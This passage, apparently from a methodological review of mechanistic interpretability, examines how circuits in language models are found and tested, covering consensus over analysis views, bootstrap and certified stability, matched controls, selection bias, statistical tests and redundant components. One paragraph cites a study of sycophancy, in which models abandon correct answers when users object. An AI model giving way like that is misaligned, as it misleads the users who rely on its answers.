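- **Noise:** edges in fewer than half of the views, which the method flags for rejection.

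Suppose the views are {a, b, c}, {a, c, d} and {a, b, d}. Edge a is in all three, so it scores 1 and forms the core. Edges b, c and d are each in two views, so they score 2/3 and are contingent. Strict consensus gives {a}, which none of the three settings produced. Lowering τ to 2/3 gives {a, b, c, d}, which includes every edge that appears in any view. No threshold gives a set between these two, because with three views no edge can score between 2/3 and 1.

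Consensus adds no information if the settings are *nested*, meaning that each view contains the one before it. Loosening the thresholds in steps produces nested views, such as {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. Only the edges in the smallest view appear in all the others, so strict consensus returns that view. With three nested settings, the consensus was identical to a single view on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh avoids this by crossing the thresholds, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges and another does the opposite. With nine crossed settings, the consensus matched a single view on only 8 of the Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

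A strict consensus cannot be larger than the smallest view, even with crossed settings. Mahale's IOI circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so their strict consensus would contain at most 10 edges.

### The evidence for CIRCUS

Parekh tested the consensus nodes by patching their activations from one prompt into another with a different answer. The average shift towards the first prompt's answer was 19.4 over 20 prompts, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence (the estimated strength of their effects). Patching every node from every view gave an average shift of 34.2.

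The consensus nodes clearly matter, but this may be little evidence that combining views helps. The appendix lists the same 17.8 gap between consensus and matched nodes among its results for three settings, and the main three-setting runs were nested. If the patching experiment used those settings, its "consensus" was just the strictest single view. Patching whole nodes also cannot test which edges between them belong in the circuit.

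The same list reports a rank correlation of 0.29 between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it. Three settings produce many tied scores, which limits the maximum correlation. If the correlation covers all the edges in the views, the reported shares of core and noise edges imply a maximum of about 0.77. Even against that maximum, 0.29 is weak, so a stability score can't replace ablating the edge.

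Other comparisons use *influence retained*, which Parekh defines as the total absolute weight of the chosen edges divided by that of all edges in the graph. This measure describes the attribution graph and is not a causal test. With five crossed settings, the consensus retained more influence than an equal number of random edges on all 20 Llama prompts but on only 20 of the 50 Gemma prompts. With nine settings, it did so on 37 of those 50.

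Neither the wins nor the losses in these counts are strong evidence, because the experiments must have calculated the score differently from its stated definition. The random edges came from the union of all views, which was about 40 times larger than the consensus. Under the stated definition, they should retain about a fortieth of the union's influence on average, yet on most Gemma prompts they matched or beat the consensus, which averaged 82%.

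The best single setting for each prompt also beat the consensus on this score for 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts. This comparison favours the single setting, because Parekh picked it after seeing the scores, and an analyst could not know in advance which setting would be best.

### When the views work but their consensus does not

Suppose a behaviour needs edge a and either b or c, and three analyses return the circuits {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b}. Each circuit can do the task, but a strict consensus keeps only the edges found in all three, and the resulting circuit, {a}, is missing an edge the task needs.

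A majority rule would solve the problem here, because b is in two of the three views. But if the model had a third interchangeable edge, d, and each analysis picked a different one, a majority rule would also leave only a. No threshold is right for every model, because a stability score describes one edge at a time, but the behaviour depends on which edges are present together.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same pattern in their copying circuits. Edges present under all five input conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Under the looser rule from the previous section, edges present in at least three of the five conditions kept nearly all of the accuracy in the four larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more redundant routes, so repeated searches are less likely to find the same one.

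A consensus set is a new circuit, and analysts must test it like any other. They should ablate everything outside it, including unselected edges between its own components, and compare its performance with that of the individual views. They should use prompts that played no part in finding the views or choosing τ. If the consensus cannot do the task when the individual views can, it is not a circuit for the behaviour, though it may still be useful as a list of shared edges.

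Strict consensus is better suited to finding edges that the behaviour requires. If every view can perform the task under the same ablation, any required edge must be in all of them, and so in the consensus. The consensus may also contain unnecessary edges, since every view might include the same one.

Single-edge ablations can miss how the edges in a consensus depend on each other. In the set {a, b, c}, removing b or c alone has no effect, but removing both breaks the behaviour. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrained models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, and could then test every subset of 19 small circuits. In 11 of them, no smaller subset could do the task. Ablating edges in pairs also revealed dependencies that single-edge tests had missed. A circuit of 13 edges has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets. The 625-edge consensus in one of Parekh's experiments has 195,000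 pairs and far too many subsets to test, so only a sample would be practical.

### Other ways to produce views

Varying the thresholds is only one way to produce views. Each alternative tests agreement against a different kind of change:

| What varies | What usually stays the same | What agreement cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis settings | Prompts and algorithm | Dependence on the choice of prompts |
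| Sample of prompts | Settings and algorithm | Dependence on the ablation or metric |
| Algorithm | Prompts, ablation and often code | An error that the algorithms share |

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) focuses on the sample of prompts. An edge has a different effect on each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, and whether it belongs in the circuit depends on its average effect over all the prompts that define the behaviour. Analysts estimate this average from a sample and keep the edges with the highest estimates. The circuit is therefore also a statistical estimate, and a small change in an edge's estimate near the cut-off can add or remove that edge.

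When edge effects were calculated exactly in GPT-2 small, their standard deviation across prompts was often about half of an edge's average effect. With *edge attribution patching* (EAP), a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients, it was often larger than the average. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, for example, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. That error matters little for an edge far from the cut-off, but it can affect whether a borderline edge is included.

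Méloux and colleagues measured the instability of whole circuits using *bootstrap resampling*, which draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They made 100 resampled datasets and repeated the search on each. The average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561, across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

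A fixed minimum overlap is much stricter for small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, and fail, while two 100-edge circuits can differ in 11 edges and pass with an overlap of 89/111, or 0.80. The circuits from the bootstrap samples also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average, which means many of these circuits were poor as well as unstable.

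Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from *non-identifiability*, in which even unlimited data could not determine a unique circuit. More prompts would improve the estimates for borderline edges but would not settle the choice between b and c if the model can use either.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to provide a formal guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs an existing search algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the component appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out. These decisions account for sampling error with 99.9% confidence.

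The guarantee covers r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all r affected examples, and the search sees the same data as before. The changes can therefore alter a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. A component with more than τ of the votes keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the published formula:

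*r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down*

With their default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one change. With p = 0.99 it would cover 59, but each run would use only about 1% of the examples.

The published theorem states that a certified component stays certified, which is slightly stronger than this argument supports. Suppose the search includes an edge unless the dataset contains one particular prompt. Without that prompt, the edge gets every vote. Adding the prompt lowers the edge's share to 60%, which is the probability of deleting that prompt. The edge still has a majority, but its share is below 95%, so the method would abstain.

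On IOI in GPT-2 small, certified circuits and ordinary circuits from the same algorithm both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones used 12.9% of the edges rather than 30%. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best configuration, which gives the certified circuits some advantage.

The image results for certified circuits are harder to interpret as faithfulness. Certified circuits raised accuracy on ImageNet from 83% to 95%, but the full model scored only 78%. Each circuit was built for one image class and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always predicted its own class would score 100%.

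The guarantee covers only the stability of the search, so a certified result can still be wrong. A search that returned the same edges regardless of its data would get a certificate for any number of changes. Certification can also produce the failure described above. If the search selects b in half of the runs and c in the other half, the method abstains on both and keeps only a.

### Why similar methods are not independent evidence

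Agreement between different algorithms seems more convincing than agreement between repeated runs of one, but less so if the algorithms could make the same mistake. Suppose three methods each select a certain irrelevant edge 10% of the time. All three select it only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if the errors all come from the same cause, in which case the second and third methods add no evidence. The misplaced hook that Huang found would be a common cause of errors for any algorithms that used the same code.

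*CircuitKIT* (2026) compared six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small. Three were versions of EAP, whose top heads overlapped with the known circuit by 0.43 to 0.50. A fourth, ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues designed to remove edges one at a time, had an overlap of 0.07. A majority vote among these four would favour whatever the three versions of EAP had in common.

ACDC's result is not good evidence against them either. Its circuit scored 0.039 for faithfulness under zero ablation, so it had lost almost all of the behaviour. But in the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, ACDC recovered at least 79% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, while EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several points, recovered at most 15% at the same circuit size. Each algorithm's circuit should therefore pass a performance test in the study at hand before it counts towards a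 consensus.

Even good circuits from different algorithms may not overlap much. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) repeated its searches with ACDC, EAP and two other methods, and found several high-quality circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them. Keeping only the edges that such circuits share could leave a set that does nothing.

Combining related methods can still be useful for finding better circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) merged the scores that different methods gave each edge by taking the average, maximum or minimum. The minimum works like strict consensus, since an edge passes a threshold only if all its scores do. This approach, combined with another search method, came first in a public competition. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the merged scores came from three versions of EAP, so the result is evidence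 for the combined circuit's performance, not three separate confirmations of each edge.

A cross-check can also depend on the analysis it is supposed to check. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt. They ranked the heads by the effect of ablating each one and chose up to 20 from the top 50. A second algorithm built a group of up to ten heads by their combined effect, but it considered only the top 30 from the same ranking. It could show that heads on this shortlist overlap in function, but it could not find a head the ranking had missed.

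Some agreement was therefore automatic. If the first procedure picked 20 heads at random from the top 50, and the second picked ten at random from the top 30, they would share four on average. If the second instead picked its ten at random from all 1,152 heads in the largest candidate set, they would share about 0.2 on average.

Disagreement between similar methods can be more informative than agreement, as long as their circuits reproduce the model's answers. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of EAP on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and one circuit had an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical one. But each of the seven circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are better described as failed circuits than as competing explanations.

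### Keeping the prompts that every condition gets right

Analysts often discard prompts that the model gets wrong, as Stöhr and colleagues did with their image pairs. *Seeing Through Circuits* defines a circuit for an image class using only images that the model classifies correctly. When a study compares several models, keeping only the prompts that all of them get right ensures that differences between the models don't come from differences in the prompts.

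*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. This requires a correct initial answer, so the study took its questions from those that all 49 of its models initially answered correctly. Only 1,032 of the 14,042 questions (7.3%) in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, met this condition. The set cannot contain more questions than the weakest model answers correctly, much as a strict consensus of edges cannot contain more edges than the smallest view.

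This kind of selection favours easy prompts, and the 1,032 questions lean towards simpler factual subjects. Models are probably more confident on these questions and less likely to give in, so the measured rates may underestimate how often they give in on harder ones. The comparison between models is fair on the selected questions, but the models could rank differently on the rest.

Selecting prompts that the model answers correctly also keeps some lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest. It gets 80% right, and a quarter of those correct answers are guesses. If the analyst requires a correct answer under two conditions, and the guesses are independent, 70% of the questions remain and one in seven of them is still a guess. The model may not be using the mechanism under study on the prompts it guessed.

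### What the discarded errors can reveal

A circuit that accounts for a model's correct answers may not account for its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested this on IOI, where GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit and three automatically discovered circuits matched the model's answers on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

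The model makes so few errors on this task that they barely affect average agreement. The 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly and 15.2% of those it got wrong, or about 98.8% overall. A rule that always chose the indirect object would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts but on none of its errors.

The researchers could trace causes of the errors that the circuit had missed. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered its agreement on correct prompts by only 0.41 percentage points. The object in the sentence was part of the cause. When the researchers replaced information from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", the expanded circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. Someone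 analyzing only correct answers would have little reason to include these heads.

Including errors in the search does not solve the problem by itself. In one test with Gemma on difficult science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, but a circuit with 1% of the edges still preserved 80.3% of the correct choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. For circuits found by ACDC on IOI, giving errors half the weight in the search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

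Part of the gap can come from differences in confidence, because models tend to make errors on close decisions, which a small disturbance can reverse. On the same science questions, one Llama circuit preserved 80.0% of all correct choices and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct choices that were as close as the errors. Its apparent weakness on errors was therefore a weakness on close decisions. On IOI, the gap remained when errors were compared with equally close correct choices.

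The circuits for right and wrong answers can also have the same main edges. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), they shared all their main edges, but one neuron was five times more active for the correct answer and another was four times more active for the incorrect one. Discarding the errors would have left the list of main edges unchanged but hidden the difference in how the model used them.

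A consensus set of prompts removes the most useful cases when the aim is to explain why two conditions give different answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compared the same model under different assigned identities. It selected questions the model answered correctly under one identity but not the other, then patched a layer's activation from the successful run into the failed one. The score was the share of questions on which patching made the correct answer the model's top choice.

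Analysts should therefore sort prompts by the unmodified model's answers before any intervention, and keep every group:

| Answers without intervention | What the prompts can test |
|---|---|
| Right in both conditions | Whether a circuit preserves correct behaviour |
| Right in only one | Whether a patch from the successful run corrects the failed one |
| Wrong in both | Whether a circuit reproduces the model's particular errors |

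A paper should give the number of prompts in each group and compare the groups by subject and by the model's confidence. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends reporting agreement separately for correct and incorrect prompts, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer. When there are more than two possible answers, it also helps to report how often the circuit corrects the model's error and how often it gives a different wrong answer. A circuit that corrects the model's errors has kept the ability to do the task but lost whatever caused them, while one that makes new errors may be damaged.

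## Controls that separate a specific effect from general damage

An ablation can lower performance simply by damaging the model. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention on a *matched control*, a comparable set of components or inputs that should not produce the effect. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, did this for *retrieval heads*, attention heads that copy information from much earlier in the text. Each prompt hid a passphrase of five random characters in a long passage and asked for it at the end. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, Bayram selected the 87 heads whose strongest attention fell on the hidden sentence in more than 10% of prompts. Zeroing these heads reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while zeroing 87 other randomly chosen heads left it at 1.00.

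The random heads rule out one explanation, that losing any 87 heads would break the task. The selected heads could still matter for everything the model does. Each alternative explanation needs its own control:

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Removing this many components does the damage, whichever they are | The chosen components matter more than typical ones |
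| Components matched by layer or activity | Any component this early, or this active, matters as much | Position or activity alone does not explain the effect |
| Unrelated tasks | The model gets worse at everything | The components matter more for this task than for the others tested |
| Reworded prompts | The effect depends on particular words or a template | The effect holds across the wordings tested |
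| Patches from a source without the relevant content | Any inserted activation would do the same | The effect depends on information in the source |

### Comparable components

Random heads are a weak control when the chosen heads are in early layers, which is why Huang also used layer-matched sets. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a 2026 study of small language models, used ten layer-matched control sets for each result. When the chosen heads were concentrated in the first layer, the damage varied widely across control sets, so a chosen set there can have a large effect and still not stand out from the controls.

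The study's largest contrast shows why a difference is safer to report than a ratio. The chosen heads had 34 times the effect of the matched ones, but the ten matched sets averaged only −0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The standard error of that average is about 1.6 points, so the true average could easily be zero, and the ratio could be almost anything. The reported ratio implies an effect of about 17 points for the chosen heads, which is roughly three standard deviations from the average control, and this comparison doesn't require dividing by a number close to zero.

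Matching the control to the target by activity also helps, because zeroing a head with a large output changes the model more than zeroing one with a small output. Matching the nominal size of the intervention may not be enough. *What Would Falsify It?* found that directions of equal length changed a model's state by different amounts, so it reports the actual size of each edit beside the result. It measures specificity as the target's effect minus the control's, and acknowledges that no control can match the target on everything except the property of interest.

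### Where the patched activation comes from

A patch can restore an answer even if the source run contributed no relevant information. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) tested this with patches meant to recover a model's answers to reasoning problems. In one test of 50 problems, activations from the clean run recovered 14 answers, a random source recovered 12, a source from another layer recovered 11, and zeros recovered 9. These differences are too small to be good evidence that the clean run's content mattered.

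In another test, one fixed activation recovered 17 of 31 answers, compared with 19 for each problem's own clean activation and only 5 for an all-zero activation. Recovery required a suitable activation there, but it did not need to contain anything about the particular problem.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies prompts that override a word's usual meaning, had a much clearer result. Patching from the matching item restored about the whole effect, or more, in all five models. Patches from other items had negative recovery on average, and even the best of them recovered less than the matching patch.

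Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, compared patches from sources that call for different answers. The model had to complete three-word patterns that followed either an ABA or an ABB rule. With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Patching 16 heads from a run with ten ABA examples raised this to 56%, whereas patching random heads left it below 1%. When the source contained ABB examples instead, the model gave the ABB answer to the same prompt 73% of the time. General damage can't explain this, because both patches changed the same heads in the same prompt, yet the answer changed with the examples in the source.

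The heads could still have been carrying the answer word rather than the rule, so Wessel patched from sources that used the same rule with entirely different words. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads that apply the rule raised accuracy on prompts with one ABA example from 60% to 83%, whether or not the source shared any words with the prompt. In Gemma, sources with different words produced only 69% of the effect. The heads therefore carry information about the rule in both models, and in Gemma they probably also carry information about the particular words.

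### Five heads with no effect

Even a well-matched control can mislead if the analyst uses the same prompts to choose components and to measure their effects. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a task, but noise gives each head's estimated effect a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. If the noise is normally distributed, the five largest estimates will average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero, so an analyst who picks those five heads will report an average effect of about 0.2 nats from noise alone.

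Comparing the top five heads with random ones on the same prompts makes the result look even stronger. No set of five heads can have a higher average than the top five, so none of 1,000 random sets will beat it, and the test will give its most significant possible result even when the top five heads do nothing.

Held-out prompts remove the problem because their noise is unrelated to the noise that got the heads selected. On new prompts, the expected average effect of the five heads is zero. If the noise is independent between heads, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.045 nats (0.1/√5), so a result near 0.2 would be very unlikely.

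Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the heads' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.1 nats as well, the top five would average about 0.31 nats on the prompts used to choose them but only 0.15 on new ones. The same applies to any other choice the analyst makes by looking at the results, such as the layer or the strength of an intervention. *What Would Falsify It?* therefore rules out choosing a site because an intervention worked there.

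The number of control draws sets a separate limit. If k of B control sets match or exceed the chosen set, then

*p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)*

The ones added in the p-value formula count the chosen set itself. If that set were no different from the 1,000 controls, it would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of ranking first by luck, so 1,000 draws cannot give a p-value below 1/1,001, however large the effect. Huang's chosen heads reached this limit, so their p-value of 0.001 does not show how far ahead of the controls they were.

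The p-value cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, with ten control sets, or below 1/2 with only one. An analyst who tests all 144 heads separately and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 144 needs at least 2,879 control sets for any head to pass. Drawing more control sets gives a better estimate of the control distribution, but it doesn't replace testing more prompts.

### Three tests for a circuit

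Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for whole circuits, based on criteria similar to those that Wang and colleagues had used for the IOI circuit. The tests cover three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

1. The circuit preserves the behaviour. It should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half. With their settings, it fails if its share of wins is significantly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
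2. The circuit contains the behaviour. Once it is gone, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
3. The circuit is minimal. Removing any of its edges should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge usually does. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and then remove an edge from one of them.

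The tests covered six published circuits. Two are synthetic circuits in transformers compiled from known programs. The others include Induction, which continues a repeated sequence, and Docstring, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Behaviour preserved | Behaviour localised | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: share of "x" so far | Pass | Pass | Pass |
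| Synthetic: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper's caption reverses the meaning of the ticks, but the text makes clear which circuits passed. The synthetic circuits are positive controls, which are necessary for interpreting a failure, according to *SteerCheck* (2026).

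An accurate circuit can fail the first test, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 5 points above it on half the prompts and 5 points below on the rest would pass. This test and faithfulness scores can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same circuit.

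Passing the first two tests can also be weak evidence. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes more easily when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often flawed circuits pass these tests.

The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. But passing the minimality test doesn't show that a circuit is the smallest possible, because the test removes one edge at a time. As *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) points out, one example is enough to show that a circuit of a given size suffices, but showing that it is the smallest requires ruling out all smaller circuits.

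Shi and colleagues also compared the four circuits from trained models with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four damaged the model more than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of it. The four circuits failed strict tests, but these comparisons show that their edges are far from arbitrary.

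In one comparison, replacing only the IOI or greater-than circuit with values from corrupted prompts did more harm than replacing the whole model. This is probably because replacing everything gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activity from two prompts. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation, so greater damage under one method does not always mean that a circuit is more important.

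### Unit tests for a mechanism

Shi and colleagues test a circuit on a single task, so a circuit could pass all three tests and also be needed for many other tasks. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes "mechanistic unit tests" to detect this. A proposed mechanism must pass four checks:

- It still works when the wording changes but the relevant content does not.
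- It does not respond to matched negatives, which are similar inputs without the relevant property.
- Intervening on it does little damage to other behaviour.
- It does better than cheap alternatives with the same budget.

For example, a circuit that is claimed to detect praise in film reviews should respond to both "The film was good" and "I loved every minute", but it should not respond in the same way to "The film was not good". If it does, it may be detecting the word "good" rather than praise. Testing reworded praise would miss this if every reworded review still contained "good", so the test also needs matched negatives.

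The paper plots the effect on the target against damage elsewhere for a range of intervention strengths, and calls the result a *specificity frontier*. Suppose intervention A lowers accuracy by 40 points on the target task and 20 on other tasks, while intervention B lowers it by 20 points on the target task and 2 on others. We can't tell from these figures which is more specific, because A is also stronger. If A still lowers accuracy on other tasks by 8 points when weakened to match B's 20-point effect on the target, then B is more specific at that level.

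The evidence for the protocol comes only from a controlled case study and a small pilot on DistilGPT2, in which a strong effect on the target hid failures involving particular words and negation. The protocol can rule out a proposed mechanism but is not a way to find one.

### Intervals that remain valid

An analyst can also get a misleading result by adding prompts until the result looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the analyst fixes the number of prompts in advance, because every additional check is another chance to be wrong. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses *confidence sequences*, which give an interval at every sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The analyst can then check the results at any time and stop when the evidence is strong enough.

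The method needs a score between 0 and 1 and a stated distribution of prompts and interventions. The simpler version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, with smaller shares for later ones. After 2,000 prompts, its margin is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size.

A second version is much more precise when scores vary little. It tests each possible value of the average score using a hypothetical gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the method excludes any value for which this happens.

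Asiaee tested both versions on IOI in GPT-2 small by patching between 3 and 13 heads from clean prompts into corrupted ones. The average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 prompts, the margins were about ±0.070 with the simpler version and ±0.005 with the betting version. For the 13 heads, the betting version established a recovery of at least 0.95 after 357 prompts, which the simpler version could not do with 2,000.

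These figures use *clipped* recovery, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below 0% as 0%. If half the prompts had 150% recovery and half had 50%, the ordinary average would be 100%, but the clipped average would be 75%.

Other heads might recover as much as the target, so a precise estimate of recovery is not evidence of specificity. But the same method can give an interval for the difference between a target and its control on the same prompts. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee compared a learned method of reducing 512 hidden units to 256 with removing units at random. The learned reduction disagreed with the original network 3.3 percentage points less often than the random one. The simpler version of the interval method gave a margin of ±6.7 points, which is too wide to exclude zero, while the betting version gave ±1.6, which does exclude it.

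Asiaee's method also lets an analyst concentrate on likely failures without changing the quantity being estimated. If the analyst samples one kind of intervention twice as often as it would occur under the stated distribution, each of those results gets half the weight.

The guarantee covers one quantity chosen in advance, so an analyst who scans 144 heads must still correct for the number of comparisons or test the selected heads on new data. The guarantee also depends on the stated interventions. The learned 256-unit version matched the digit network in 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. As Asiaee notes, a reliable estimate of a score does not show that the score captures the mechanism.

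### What the retrieval heads still need

Bayram's result supports the limited claim that, under zero ablation, the 87 heads are collectively necessary for OLMo-2-7B to find these passphrases and a typical group of 87 heads is not. The contrast also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, where zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.58 and zeroing 58 random heads had no effect. Choosing and testing the heads on the same data is less of a concern than usual, because Bayram chose them by their attention rather than by the effect of removing them.

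Drawing several control sets from the same layers would show whether position explains the difference. The score should also be more sensitive. Bayram counted an answer as correct only if all five characters were right, so a model that still copied four of them would score zero. If each character had an independent 60% chance of being right, accuracy would be about 8%. The log-probability of the passphrase would reveal partial damage, including any caused by removing the random heads.

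Other tasks are also needed to support Bayram's claim of a "double dissociation", which requires a second task that depends on the other heads and not on the retrieval heads. Without one, the retrieval heads could be essential for language in general. Useful comparisons would include ordinary text, questions that need no copying, and passphrases placed only a few words before the question. Rewording the hidden sentence and using other kinds of facts would test whether the result depends on this particular prompt.

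Bayram did run some of these controls in a separate experiment that zeroed only the 16 of each head's 128 dimensions that encode position most coarsely. In OLMo, doing this to 30 retrieval heads lowered accuracy to 0.885, while doing it to other heads in the same layers left accuracy at 1.00. *Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.9% on ordinary passages. In Qwen, accuracy fell to 0.31 and perplexity rose by 10%, so the damage there was less specific. Neither result establishes how well the models predict ordinary text when the heads are removed completely.

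In Mistral-7B, another open model, the partial intervention had an effect of only 0.14 when applied to the supposed retrieval heads, but the same change to the layer-matched control heads reduced accuracy to zero. Bayram concluded that the attention test had picked the wrong heads, and selected new ones with a stricter test that measured attention back to the passphrase as the model produced it. Intervening on the new heads reduced accuracy to zero, while the control intervention left it at 1.00. Bayram's conclusion is plausible, but it needs confirmation on new prompts because Bayram changed the selection method after a control had failed and reports only one run.

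The most direct test of a copying role would use two prompts that differ only in their passphrases. If the heads carry the passphrase, patching their activations from the first prompt into the second should make the model give the first passphrase. Patching random heads, or patching the same heads from a passage without a passphrase, should not have this effect. Quirke adds a check that patching a prompt with its own activations changes nothing. Quirke also warns that a shift in probabilities without a change in the preferred answer shows only that a patch affects the model. If the answer did change to the first passphrase, that would be good evidence that the heads carry the copied information, though earlier components might still decide what to copy.

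## Why an important component can show no effect

A researcher can correctly remove an important component from a model that does the task and still measure no effect. This usually happens because one component's effect depends on what the others are doing. Another component may do the same job, or later components may change their output and make up for the loss. A fast approximation can also give a score near zero to a component whose true effect is large.

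### When either component is enough

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, and we score it 1 if present and 0 if absent. Ablation starts from a clean run, in which both components work, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run starts with neither component working.

| Intervention | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no change | 1 | 1 |
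| Ablate A | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, no change | 0 | 0 |
| Patch in clean A | 1 | 0 |
| Patch in clean B | 1 | 0 |
| Patch in clean A and B | 1 | 1 |

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, ablating component A or B alone shows no effect when either is enough to produce the behaviour, and patching A or B alone shows no effect when the behaviour needs both. Changing A and B together reveals an effect in both cases.

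Ablation and patching will both miss component B if the behaviour needs A together with either B or C. Ablating B has no effect while C works, and patching clean B into a corrupted run has no effect while A is corrupted. B's role appears only when the researcher also removes C.

Two components may be redundant if removing both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found this in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 logits and ablating MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

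The gap is larger on the IOI task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the three name mover heads and the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 by 0.28, removing the backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30.

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 487,344 groups of three, so researchers need some way to decide which components to remove together.

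### Later components that make up for a loss

In the table, B does the same thing whether or not A works. In real models, later components can also change their output when an earlier one is removed, which researchers call *self-repair*.

To measure self-repair, researchers first calculate a head's *direct effect*, the amount that its own output adds to the right answer's logit without passing through later components. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 logits, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this definition:

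*self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect*

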